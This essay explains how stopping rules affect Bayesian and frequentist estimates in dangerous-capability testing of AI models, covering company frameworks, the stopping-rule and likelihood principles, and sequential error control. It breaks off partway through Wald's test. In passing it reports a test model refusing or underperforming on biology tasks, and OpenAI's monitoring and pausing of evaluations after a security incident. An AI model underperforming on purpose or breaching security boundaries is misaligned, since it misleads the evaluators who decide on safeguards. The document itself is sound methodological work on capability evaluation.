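# Stopping rules and Bayesian estimates in dangerous-capability testing: when an early halt or an extension leaves the estimate unchanged

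## Staged testing for dangerous capabilities and the question it raises

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as designing a pathogen, breaking into well-defended computer networks or taking over the work of AI researchers. AI developers run these tests before releasing a new model, and outside evaluators, including some government bodies, run their own. Developers use the results to decide whether to release the model, which safeguards to release it with, and sometimes whether to continue developing it.

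Testers rarely run every test at once. They start with inexpensive ones, look at the results, and then stop or continue. Statisticians have disagreed for decades about how this affects the final estimate. Frequentists judge a procedure by how often it would go wrong over many repetitions, so they count every extra look at the data as another chance of a wrong verdict, which the analysis must correct for. Bayesians instead update a probability distribution for the unknown quantity, and many of them accept the *stopping-rule principle*, which holds that, given the data, the rule for ending collection is irrelevant to the evidence. The principle applies only if the rule is uninformative, meaning that the decision to stop depends only on the recorded data and on things unrelated to the unknown quantity.

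### What a test consists of

An *attempt* is one run of a model on one test task, which a grader scores as a success or a failure. Testers repeat each task because the model's output varies from run to run, so it can solve a task once and fail it the next time. They want to estimate the *success rate*, the probability that the model succeeds on one attempt under a stated set-up. The set-up includes the *elicitation*, which is the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing power that testers use to bring out what the model can do. Testers cannot observe the success rate directly, so they infer it from the sequence of successes and failures.

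Real tests often use finer scores than pass or fail. Anthropic's *System Card* for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, includes a typical set. Two long virology tasks ask the model to plan the acquisition of a pathogen from end to end. Anthropic had declared any score above 0.80 notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a virology quiz with images, the threshold was the average score of human experts, 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. In a third test, the model designs DNA fragments meant to evade screening at gene-synthesis companies. To reach even the lower of two levels of concern, the model had to meet all five grading criteria for all ten target pathogens, and it did so for only one.

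From these scores and its other evidence, Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed the company's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns significant help to people with basic technical training. One of the virology scores exceeded its cutoff by only a hundredth, and a few more trials might have moved it below. That margin mattered little here because Anthropic had already chosen to treat earlier models as over the threshold, but it could matter a good deal when a developer is deciding whether a model is the first to cross.

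### Thresholds and stages in the company frameworks

Each company sets its thresholds in a document that describes which capabilities would call for stronger safeguards. Among the three largest developers, the oldest such document now in use is the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. It sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI will not deploy it without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical threshold creates a qualitatively new route to severe harm, and safeguards must be in place during its development. OpenAI says it will halt further development at that level until it has specified which safeguards would suffice.

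That version of the Preparedness Framework has remained in use. When OpenAI issued a separate document on legal compliance in May 2026, it described the framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August, OpenAI promised a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but on 1 September it still used the framework's Critical threshold to classify a model in *Path to Astra*.

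Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, describes its thresholds in words. The threshold for automated AI research is met if Anthropic's models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, also starts by identifying capability levels that would be dangerous without further precautions. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

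All three companies spread their testing over time. OpenAI pairs *scalable* evaluations, which can keep up with frequent releases, with periodic "deeper dives" that check whether the scalable ones can be trusted. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model (saved copies from different points in training) and bases its final verdict on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists protocols for detecting dangerous capability levels throughout a model's life.

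Cost explains much of the reason for testing in stages. An automated quiz needs little more than computing time. Anthropic's tabletop exercise for Mythos 5.1 needed five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, for 16 hours, and then independent experts to grade the results. Uplift trials, which measure how much a model's help improves people's performance on a task, are also expensive. Anthropic may skip them for a model that does not advance the frontier of capabilities, because they are unlikely to change the assessment. Developers can therefore use the results of a cheap first stage to decide whether to run an expensive one.

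A quick screen can be inconclusive. In June 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The set was deliberately minimal and meant to give a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, which METR would have had if the model had failed most of the tasks. Instead, the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR reported that it would need to develop more hard tasks to establish a bound by testing alone. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement on trends across earlier models and information from Anthropic as well as on the tests.

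How much testing is enough therefore remains largely a matter of judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on these system cards, complains about this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He calls the assessment of each new model "a function of vibes" and asks what higher number would have triggered Anthropic's next biological threshold, though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. A *stopping rule*, the rule that determines when data collection ends, exists even if nobody has written it down, but outsiders then have a hard time finding out what it was.

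### Why testers halt or extend

Testers sometimes stop because a model has plainly crossed a threshold and further attempts will not change the decision. Anthropic says that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary safeguards are already in place. Testers can also stop after a long run of failures because they conclude that the model is nowhere near dangerous. Stopping for either reason is an example of *optional stopping*, the practice of ending or extending data collection because of the results so far. It requires an *interim look*, an inspection of the results before testing is finished.

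Other tests stop for reasons that have little to do with the scores. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days, and an outside evaluator in that position stops when the access ends. Tests also stop when money or computing power runs out.

Halts caused by safety incidents are harder to classify. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused runs in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided workload by workload what could resume, and in mid-August a significant number of workloads, including evaluations, were still paused. OpenAI's monitoring system now also covers all tool-using evaluations of its more capable models. When the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is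 false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An evaluation might therefore end because of something the model did during the run, and the recorded successes and failures may not show this.

Testers extend evaluations for equally mixed reasons. The result may be ambiguous. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability, but it reached a firm verdict after further evaluations. Testers may also suspect that weak elicitation has hidden some of the model's capabilities. Anthropic admitted in an October 2024 self-review, kept on its policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026), that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation. Some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of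 several answers. Elicitation is still imperfect, and even the version of Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic had stripped of its safeguards for testing occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks, although the company does not think this affected its conclusions.

Contaminated tasks are another reason to extend testing. If a task or its solution was in the model's training data, a success may show only that the model memorized the answer. The testers then have to write new tasks and run more attempts.

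### A small Bayesian estimate

Suppose a lab runs one task 20 times and the model succeeds twice. What should the lab believe about the success rate, θ?

A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution for θ before the data come in. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly over every value from 0 to 1. Next comes the *likelihood*: the probability of the observed data, read as a function of θ. If the attempts are independent and share one success rate, a particular sequence with s successes and f failures has the probability

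θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ.

With two successes and 18 failures, the likelihood is θ²(1 − θ)¹⁸. This is about 0.0015 at θ = 0.1 and about 0.00000095 at θ = 0.5. The data are therefore nearly 1,600 times as probable if the model succeeds 10% of the time as if it succeeds 50% of the time.

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the *posterior*, the distribution for θ after the data have come in. Here the arithmetic is unusually kind. The uniform prior belongs to a family called the Beta distributions, in which Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. Uniform is Beta(1, 1). Multiplying by the likelihood only adds to the exponents, so the posterior is

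Beta(1 + s, 1 + f),

with mean (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). For two successes and 18 failures that is Beta(3, 19), with a mean of 3/22, or about 14%. A *credible interval* is a range that holds θ with a stated posterior probability. The 95% credible interval here, leaving 2.5% in each tail, runs from about 3% to 30%. The posterior also answers questions about thresholds directly: the probability that the success rate exceeds 20% is about 18%.

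If the lab now runs 20 more attempts and sees three successes and 17 failures, it adds those counts to the old ones and gets Beta(6, 36). Starting again from the uniform prior with all five successes and 35 failures gives the same answer. The mean, 6/42, is still about 14%, but the 95% interval has narrowed to roughly 6% to 26%, and the probability that the success rate is above 20% has fallen to about 14%.

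### The question

This calculation does not use the lab's reason for stopping at 20 attempts or for going on to 40. Suppose one lab fixed its sample at 20 attempts before it began, and a second planned 40 but looked halfway, saw only two successes and halted. Both recorded two successes and 18 failures. May the second lab publish Beta(3, 19), as the first does? Suppose a third lab planned 20 attempts, was worried by seeing two successes, and ran 20 more. May it publish Beta(6, 36), the posterior it would have published had it planned 40 from the start? The general question is whether a lab that halts or extends a test because of what it has seen may publish the same posterior that it would have published from the same data with a fixed sample size.

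The answer depends partly on whether the data record is complete. The calculation uses every attempt the lab made, so a lab that drops its first 20 attempts and reports only the second 20 has done a different calculation. The reason for stopping also matters. The second lab stopped because of two recorded successes, but an engineer who stops a run after seeing something alarming in the logs may know something about the model that isn't in the scores. The choice of prior matters too. The uniform prior above did not depend on the testing plan, but some Bayesian methods derive the prior from the plan, and under those the first two labs would start with different priors.

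An extension can also change what is being measured. If the third lab gave the model better tools for its second 20 attempts, all 40 may no longer share one success rate. Whether the stopping rule matters also depends on how the posterior is used. A lab may report it as what to believe about one model, given the evidence. A regulator may want to clear every model whose posterior is below a threshold, and to know how often that policy would clear dangerous ones. That frequency can change with the stopping rule even when the posterior for a given record does not.

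## Why the stopping rule drops out of the posterior

The full record of a staged test includes the scores and the decision to continue or stop after each attempt. Those decisions are data, so a Bayesian should take them into account, but doing so leaves the posterior unchanged as long as the stopping rule is uninformative.

### The cancellation

Call the outcomes of the attempts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, each a success or a failure. After attempt i the lab makes a decision dᵢ, which is "continue" every time until the last, when it is "stop". To get the probability of the whole record, multiply the probabilities of its parts in the order in which they happened: first outcome, first decision, second outcome, second decision, and so on. Grouping the outcomes together and the decisions together gives

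P(record | θ) = [P(x₁ | θ) × … × P(xₙ | θ)] × [P(d₁ | x₁) × … × P(dₙ | x₁, …, xₙ)].

The first bracket is θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ, the likelihood from before. Call the second bracket D. It contains no θ, because the lab decided on the basis of the scores and not of the success rate behind them. Bayes' theorem then gives

p(θ | record) = p(θ) θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ D ÷ ∫ p(t) tˢ(1 − t)ᶠ D dt,

where p(θ) is the prior and the integral runs over every possible success rate t from 0 to 1. D is the same number for all of them, so it comes out of the integral and cancels against the D in the numerator.

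The lab that planned 40 attempts halted at 20 after seeing two successes. If the team had a 70% chance of stopping on seeing that score, D is 0.7. Multiplying by D lowers the likelihood at a success rate of 10% from 0.00150 to 0.00105, and at 20% from 0.000721 to 0.000504. The likelihood at 10% is 2.08 times the likelihood at 20% with or without D, and the posterior is still Beta(3, 19). The lab that extended its test from 20 attempts to 40 has some other D, which also does not depend on θ, and its posterior is Beta(6, 36).

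*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2020) gives a shorter proof for deterministic stopping rules. The outcomes and the rule together determine where the lab stopped. The probability of stopping there, given the outcomes, is therefore 1 whatever the success rate, so D is 1.

D can depend on θ indirectly, and Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, gives a formal definition that excludes such dependence. The chance of stopping may depend on another unknown, such as the testers' patience, provided that any degree of patience is possible alongside any success rate and that a Bayesian's prior beliefs about the two are independent. If the testers were patient because they already suspected that the model was strong, the length of the test is evidence about the model and the cancellation fails.

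Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The likelihood principle*, warn against a common misreading of this condition. A stopping rule is informative only if stopping reveals something about the success rate that the recorded outcomes do not. Under a plan to stop at the first success, weak models run for longer, so the number of attempts is strong evidence about the success rate. But the recorded outcomes already include that number, so the rule is not informative.

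### One success in 30 attempts

Suppose two labs run the same task on the same model, and each records 29 failures followed by a success. One lab had planned exactly 30 attempts, while the other had planned to continue until the first success. Both want to know whether the success rate is below 10%.

A frequentist might answer with a *p-value*: the probability, if the success rate were exactly 10%, of a result at least as low as the one observed. For the lab that planned 30 attempts, the results at least as low are no successes and one success, with a total probability of

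0.9³⁰ + 30 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.184.

For the lab that waited for a success, the results at least as extreme as the one observed are all the runs in which the first success comes at attempt 30 or later. These runs all begin with 29 failures, which has a probability of 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047, if the success rate is 10%. By the usual 5% standard, this lab may announce that the success rate is below 10%, but the other lab may not.

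The Bayesian calculation gives both labs the same answer. The probability of exactly one success in 30 planned attempts is 30θ(1 − θ)²⁹, because the success could have come on any of the 30 attempts. The probability that the first success comes on attempt 30 is θ(1 − θ)²⁹. The factor of 30 does not involve θ, so it cancels just as D did. With a uniform prior, each lab gets Beta(2, 30), which has a mean of 6.25% and gives a 17.0% probability that the success rate is 10% or more.

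Berger and Wolpert use a similar pair of experiments, each with nine successes and three failures, tested against a success rate of 50%. The p-value is 0.073 if the experimenter planned 12 observations and 0.034 if the experimenter planned to stop at the third failure.

The p-values differ because each includes the probabilities of results that did not occur, and the plan determines which results could have occurred. Steele (2013), in *Persistent experimenters, stopping rules, and statistical inference*, argues that the two schools disagree because, once the outcome is recorded, other possible outcomes matter only in classical (frequentist) inference. Before the test, Bayesians and frequentists both consider them. If the model's true success rate were one in a thousand, waiting for a success would take 1,000 attempts on average, which is a good reason to prefer another design. Sprenger (2009),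 in *Evidence and Experimental Design in Sequential Trials*, defends the view that the stopping rule matters for planning an experiment but not for judging the evidence afterwards.

### Where the principle came from

The statistician George Barnard proposed the stopping-rule principle in papers of 1947 and 1949. According to Berger and Wolpert, he was reluctant to let an experimenter's intentions affect the conclusions drawn from data. In the summer of 1952 Barnard explained the idea to Leonard Savage, later a leading advocate of Bayesian statistics, who thought it scandalous. *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage and colleagues, 1962) records the discussion at a 1959 meeting, where Savage told this story and added that he could now "scarcely believe that some people resist an idea so patently right".

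Barnard originally argued that the design of a sequential experiment amounts to what the experimenter intended to do, which nobody else can observe. This argument did not persuade Savage, who relied on Bayes' theorem instead. Dennis Lindley had published an informal Bayesian proof for particular models in 1957. In 1961 Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer proved a version that also covered continuous measurements and introduced the terms *informative* and *noninformative* for stopping rules.

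Barnard had partly changed his mind by the 1959 meeting. He said there that the stopping rule is irrelevant when choosing among specified hypotheses, but relevant when checking whether data agree with a single hypothesis with no specified alternative. His example was a researcher who keeps testing for extrasensory perception until the results reach a one-in-ten-thousand significance level. Barnard would then look at how long this took and, if it took very long, call the evidence weak. Savage replied that the alternatives are clear enough in this case, because if the subject's average score is not the chance score, it is presumably a little higher.

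Barnard still accepted the principle where the alternatives are specified. Estimating a success rate meets that condition, since every value of θ between 0 and 1 is a specified alternative. Checking whether the attempts were independent may not meet it.

Lindley asked the same meeting whether anybody wanted estimates that took account of the stopping rule. Maurice Bartlett gave a partial answer, using an example of six successes in 100 observations. With a fixed sample, the natural estimate is 6/100. If the experimenter had stopped at the sixth success, an *unbiased* estimate, one that is right on average over many repetitions, would be 5/99, which leaves out the final success. For the lab that waited for its first success and got it at attempt 30, the same formula gives 0/29, an estimated success rate of zero for a model that has just succeeded. Bartlett agreed that unbiasedness was unimportant.

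### The broader likelihood principle

The stopping-rule principle applies to experiments that produced the same data and differ only in when they would have stopped. The *likelihood principle* is more general. It holds that, for any two experiments on the same unknown quantity, all the evidence in the data about that quantity lies in the likelihood, up to a constant factor. The likelihood principle implies the stopping-rule principle, because a noninformative stopping rule only multiplies the likelihood by a constant.

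Berger and Wolpert use an example without a stopping rule to show that the likelihood principle applies more widely. Two experiments each have three possible results, and each compares the same two hypotheses. In one experiment, the first result has a probability of 0.90 under hypothesis A and 0.09 under hypothesis B. In the other, the probabilities are 0.26 and 0.026. The first result therefore favours A by ten to one in both experiments and, under the likelihood principle, is equally strong evidence in both. If an experimenter accepts A after the first result and B after any other, then in the first experiment they will wrongly reject A 10% of the time when A is true and wrongly accept it 9% of the time when B is true. In the second experiment, these error rates are 74% and 2.6%, so a frequentist would report the two experiments as very different.

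Allan Birnbaum made the likelihood principle famous in 1962 by deriving it from two premises that many frequentists already accepted. The first, *conditionality*, is that if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, only the experiment that was run provides evidence. The second, *sufficiency*, is that if a summary of the data keeps everything relevant to the unknown quantity, two results with the same summary are equivalent evidence about that quantity.

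The example of one success in 30 attempts shows how the proof works. Suppose a lab tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the lab runs 30 attempts, and if it lands tails, the lab runs attempts until the first success. The result "heads, one success in 30" is 30 times as probable as "tails, first success at attempt 30", whatever θ is. So if we know only that one of these two results occurred, the probability of heads is 30/31 for every θ, and learning how the coin landed would tell us nothing more about θ. A summary that merges the two results is therefore sufficient, and by the sufficiency premise they are equally good evidence within the coin-toss experiment. By the conditionality premise, each is also as good as the same result from a lab that never tossed a coin. So a lab that planned 30 attempts and a lab that planned to stop at the first success have the same evidence. The reasoning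 works for any pair of results whose likelihoods are proportional.

This proof uses no prior, so it troubled people who did not want to become Bayesians. Birnbaum eventually became one of them and, according to Berger and Wolpert, came close to rejecting the likelihood principle. The converse of the theorem also holds, so anyone who accepts the principle must accept both premises. Berger and Wolpert also require that the statistical model be fully specified and that the unknown quantity be the same in both experiments.

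### Intuitions in its favour

*Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* (Wagenmakers, Gronau and Vandekerckhove, 2019) argues from how learning works outside statistics. A detective follows clues until the case seems solved, and doesn't discount fingerprint evidence just because the investigation would have continued without it. Cats learning to escape from a puzzle box, children learning to speak and AlphaGo learning to play Go all update on feedback without correcting for when it might end. The paper concludes that only frequentist statisticians seem to care about stopping rules.

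This is persuasive for learners who update for their own purposes and see everything that happened, but less so for a lab that reports to others, who may wonder whether they have the whole record. Wagenmakers and colleagues also describe a case in which watching the evidence can mislead a Bayesian. They simulated three data sets with no true effect and tracked the *Bayes factor*, the ratio of the data's probabilities under two hypotheses. When the hypotheses were "no effect" and "some effect", the ratio increasingly favoured "no effect". When they were "negative effect" and "positive effect", both false, the ratio drifted back and forth, so a researcher willing to wait could have stopped when it favoured either one.

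Berger and Wolpert use an example from earlier work by Berger and Donald Berry to show a problem for frequentists. A scientist brings a statistician 100 observations with a test statistic of 2.0, just beyond the usual 5% cutoff of 1.96. The statistician asks what the scientist would have done if the result had not been significant, and the scientist says he would have taken another 100 observations. Because that plan allows two chances of success, the cutoff for each test rises to 2.18, so the result is no longer significant and the scientist has to collect the second batch. If the statistic for all 200 observations is then 2.1, the result is still not significant, although it would have been if the scientist had not looked halfway. If it is 2.2, the statistician asks about plans for a third batch. Those plans depend on whether a grant is renewed, so the interpretation of the data does too.

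The statistician is right to ask these questions if error rates are what matter, but Berger and Wolpert fault that premise.

### Objections to the arguments

In *Stopping rules as experimental design* (*European Journal for Philosophy of Science*, 2019), Fletcher examines five arguments for the principle and rejects them all. These arguments are meant to persuade people who have not already adopted a Bayesian framework. They do not include the cancellation, and Fletcher agrees that the usual Bayesian measures of evidence, which depend only on prior and posterior probabilities, satisfy the principle.

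Fletcher suggests testing Barnard's argument from hidden intentions by replacing the words "stopping rule" with "experimental design" and seeing whether it still sounds convincing. Scientists write down the rest of an experiment's design so that others can repeat the work, so it isn't hidden in the experimenter's head. Courts also routinely establish intentions, and psychologists measure them with questionnaires. Fletcher's reply is good where a written protocol exists, but weaker where a developer never wrote down its stopping rule, as can happen in capability testing.

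Colin Howson and Peter Urbach describe a variant in which two collaborators privately follow different stopping rules and the data happen to satisfy both. It seems absurd that nobody can interpret the result until they settle whose rule was the real one. Fletcher replies that a frequentist can analyse the data under each plausible rule and report what the analyses have in common. For one success in 30 attempts, the p-values are 0.184 and 0.047, which fall on opposite sides of the 5% line, so the frequentist can report both but can't say whether the result is significant.

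Sprenger's argument from deception is that a scientist who fabricates data risks exposure when others fail to replicate the result, but nobody can prove that a scientist lied about when they had intended to stop. Fletcher answers with the case of Joseph Weber, who announced in the 1960s that he had detected gravitational waves. Other groups could not reproduce the finding, and by 1977 Weber had lost all credibility in that field, although he had not falsified his data. The case shows that failed replications can discredit a result produced by a poor design. But Weber had made his design available to other researchers, so the case does not show that they would have caught him if he had lied about it.

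Two more arguments are practical. The first is that nobody can list in advance everything that might end an experiment. Fletcher replies that the analysis needs only the approximate probability of stopping at each point and can ignore remote possibilities, such as a meteor hitting the laboratory. The second is that frequentists must throw away good data when nobody knows the stopping rule. Fletcher considers this circular, because data collected under an unknown stopping rule are "good" only if the rule is irrelevant. He accepts that the principle makes analysis easier, but objects that ease alone does not justify it, since a method that allowed any conclusion would be easier still.

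The fifth argument, also Sprenger's, is that a frequentist test that accounts for the stopping rule leads to incoherent preferences between decisions. Fletcher shows that the same proof also applies to a test that accepts or rejects at random and does not depend on the stopping rule. The incoherence must therefore have another source, which he identifies as testing at a fixed significance level.

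Berger and Wolpert give a different decision-theoretic argument, which Fletcher explicitly leaves aside and which is harder to dismiss. Suppose the lab that tosses a coin to choose its design gets 29 failures and then a success. That exact sequence is equally probable under both designs. A statistician who wants unbiased estimates will report 1/30 after heads and 0 after tails. If the true success rate is 5%, reporting the average, 1/60, in both cases reduces the average squared error for this sequence from 0.00139 to 0.00111. The reduction is the same for every other success rate, so reporting the average is better whatever the true rate is. Average squared error is a frequentist standard, and by that standard it is a mistake to let the estimate depend on the stopping rule. A frequentist can still reply that they want to control something other than squared error, such as how often a test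 clears a dangerous model.

### Measures of evidence that depend on the stopping rule

Daniel Steel challenged the principle from a Bayesian standpoint in his 2003 paper "A Bayesian way to make stopping rules matter". As Fletcher explains, Steel noticed an unstated assumption in the usual claim that Bayesians must treat stopping rules as irrelevant to evidence. The claim holds if the strength of evidence for a hypothesis depends only on its prior and posterior probabilities, but some measures of confirmation (the degree to which data support a hypothesis) also depend on other things.

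With a uniform prior again, the lab that planned 30 attempts has a 0.268 probability of getting exactly one success if the success rate is below 10%, and a 0.0061 probability if it is not. The corresponding probabilities for the lab that waited for a success are 30 times smaller, at 0.0089 and 0.00020. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 44 for both labs, but the difference between them is 0.262 for the first lab and 0.0087 for the second. A Bayesian who uses the ratio to measure how strongly the result confirms that the rate is below 10% will treat the labs alike, but one who uses the difference will not.

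Defenders of the principle can fairly reply that the discrepancy in this example comes from discarding the order of the results. If the first lab also records that its one success came last, its difference drops to 0.0087 and the labs agree. The difference also shrinks in proportion to D, so tossing an unrelated coin to decide whether to stop would have halved it, which is odd for a measure of evidence about an AI model. Whichever measure a Bayesian prefers, the posterior is still Beta(2, 30). Steel's point limits what Bayesians can claim about the word "evidence", but a lab that reports a posterior does not need a measure of confirmation.

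### The objection from reliability

The medical statistician Peter Armitage raised a more fundamental objection at the 1959 meeting. He accepted the mathematics and thought it "quite clear" that posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule, but he counted this against them. If somebody deliberately keeps sampling until the data are far from a hypothesis, Armitage said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". Savage replied that someone who tries to sample until the data justify an unjustifiable conclusion cannot be sure of succeeding.

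The philosopher Deborah Mayo has pressed the objection since the 1990s. In *Who is allowed to cheat* (Mayo, 2013), she denies that frequentists are interested in anyone's intentions. She argues that a stopping rule matters because it changes how capable the test is of detecting an error, a change reflected in its error probabilities. In *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs* (Mayo, 2025), she argues that likelihood ratios measure only how well hypotheses fit the data relative to each other, not how reliable that comparison is.

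Fletcher (2023) restates the objection without p-values, so that Bayesians cannot dismiss it as a frequentist prejudice. An experimenter catches fruit flies one at a time to learn whether 50% or 60% of a population have white eyes. The experimenter plans to stop as soon as the data favour 60%, or at the seventh fly at the latest. If the true figure is 50%, the experiment still has a 73% chance of ending with data that favour 60%, compared with 50% if the plan were to catch only one fly. Yet under the stopping-rule principle, if the longer experiment stops after one white-eyed fly, its evidence is exactly as good as that of a single-fly experiment with the same result.

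A Bayesian can answer that the evidence is very weak in both cases. One white-eyed fly favours 60% over 50% by a factor of only 1.2, and the longer experiment can never end with stronger evidence for 60%. The experiment often misleads, but only slightly, and a posterior calculated from its data would barely differ from the prior. Fletcher does not expect to convert committed Bayesians. He wants to make them acknowledge the principle's drawback, which is that an experiment's chance of misleading has no bearing on the strength of its evidence once the result is in.

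## How error rates are held fixed across interim looks

Testers who take Fletcher's objection seriously want to know beforehand how likely a plan is to give a wrong verdict, and to keep that chance from growing each time they look at the results. Statisticians have designed such plans since the 1940s. The plans change how much evidence testers need before they act, but not how the posterior is calculated.

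### Why repeated looks raise the error rate

In a capability test, the more serious mistake is to clear a dangerous model. The *missed-danger rate* is the share of dangerous models that a test clears. Suppose a lab treats a success rate of at least 10% as dangerous. It clears a model if a model with a success rate of exactly 10% would have less than a 5% chance of getting that few successes or fewer. No successes in 29 attempts meets this standard, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. So do one success in 46 attempts and two in 61.

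A lab that picked one of these sample sizes in advance would clear just under 5% of the models whose success rate is 10%. If the lab instead looks at all three points and clears the model at the first one it passes, a 10% model has a 4.7% chance of passing at attempt 29. If the model succeeds once in the first 29 attempts and never in the next 17, it passes at attempt 46, which adds 2.5%. Passing only at attempt 61 adds another 1.8%. The missed-danger rate is therefore 9.0%, nearly twice the rate for a single look. The rate doesn't triple because many records that pass at one look would also pass at another.

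In 1969, Peter Armitage, C. K. McPherson and B. C. Rowe published the standard figures for how repeated looks at the data raise the false positive rate. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 8% with two looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics*, found similar figures for one-sided tests when they simulated trials of a drug with no effect. In trials of up to 500 observations, the error rate was 8% with two looks, 13% with five, 17% with ten and 40% with a look after every observation, and it would approach 100% if a trial could continue indefinitely.

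A Bayesian rule can have the same problem. Massonnaud and colleagues also simulated trials that declared success when the posterior probability of a benefit exceeded 95%. With a very wide prior, the error rates matched the frequentist ones at every number of looks. A narrow prior centred on "no effect" kept the error rate between 1% and 4% but made real effects harder to detect. When an effect was large enough for the ordinary single-look trial to detect it 80% of the time, the trial with the narrow prior detected it 61% of the time with one look and 70% with 500.

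In the capability example, a Bayesian lab with a uniform prior might clear a model once the posterior probability that its success rate is 10% or more falls below 5%. That happens after 28 attempts with no successes, 45 with one or 60 with two, each one attempt fewer than the frequentist rule requires. A lab that checks at those three points would clear 9.8% of the models whose success rate is exactly 10%.

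An interim look raises the missed-danger rate only if the lab can clear a model at that look. A lab that stops early only when a model appears dangerous gives dangerous models no extra chance to pass. Zhou and Ji (2023), in *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, make the same point about drug trials, where stopping because a drug appears useless lowers the rate of false positives. However, the lab will flag more harmless models.

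### Stricter thresholds at each look

The simplest remedy is to demand stronger evidence at every look. In 1977 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using one threshold throughout, set so that the error rate over all the looks together comes to the intended figure. In the capability example with three looks, the lab can require a probability below 2.5% each time instead of 5%:

| Successes allowed | Attempts needed at the 5% threshold | Attempts needed at the 2.5% threshold |
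|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 36 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 2 | 61 | 70 |

With the longer records, the missed-danger rate over all three looks is 4.6%.

The stricter threshold raises the maximum sample size, but early stopping can bring the average below what a single analysis would need. According to Massonnaud and colleagues, a trial that needs 500 observations with a single analysis needs up to 627 with five looks under Pocock's method. If the drug has the effect the trial was designed to find, however, the trial stops after 394 observations on average. Ten looks barely lower this average further, and with 500 looks it rises to 456.

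In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed thresholds that start extremely strict and relax with each look. With five looks and an overall two-sided error rate of 5%, Pocock's method requires a p-value below 0.016 every time, while theirs requires one below about five in a million at the first look and 0.041 at the last. A trial under their rule hardly ever stops at the first look, but its final threshold is only slightly stricter than the 0.05 that would apply without interim looks. Their method suits testers who want to stop early only in blatant cases, but those who need to save money by stopping early in clear ones are better served by Pocock's.

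Both of these *group-sequential* methods require testers to fix the number and timing of looks in advance. Gordon Lan and David DeMets relaxed that requirement in 1983 with *alpha spending*, named after the usual symbol for the tolerated error rate. The testers decide beforehand how much of the tolerated error rate they may use by each stage of the test. At each look, they calculate which results they can act on without exceeding that amount.

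Suppose the lab has a maximum of 70 attempts and lets its 5% error allowance grow in proportion to the attempts made. By attempt 36, it can use up to 2.6%, and clearing models with no successes uses 2.3%. By attempt 54, it can use up to 3.9%, and also clearing models with one success brings the total to 3.6%. This matches the plan in the table. But if a deadline moves the second look from attempt 54 to attempt 45, the lab can use only 3.2% by then. Clearing models with one success at that point would bring the total to 5.7%, so a lab with that record has to keep testing.

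The lab may move a look for reasons unrelated to the results, but if it brings one forward because the record so far is favourable, the error-rate calculation no longer holds. A lab that reaches attempt 70 with three successes has almost no error allowance left, so it cannot extend the test by 30 attempts, clear the model and still claim a 5% error rate. It can still add those 30 attempts to its posterior.

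### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* during the Second World War. It permits a look after every observation, has no maximum length, and compares two specified hypotheses. After each attempt, testers divide the probability of the record under one hypothesis by its probability under the other, and stop when the ratio is large or small enough.

Suppose a lab treats a 10% success rate as dangerous and a 1% rate as safe, and accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction. Wald's rule is to stop testing when the results are 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as probable at one rate as at the other. Each success is ten times as probable at the dangerous rate as at the safe one, while each failure is only 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 times as probable at the safe rate.

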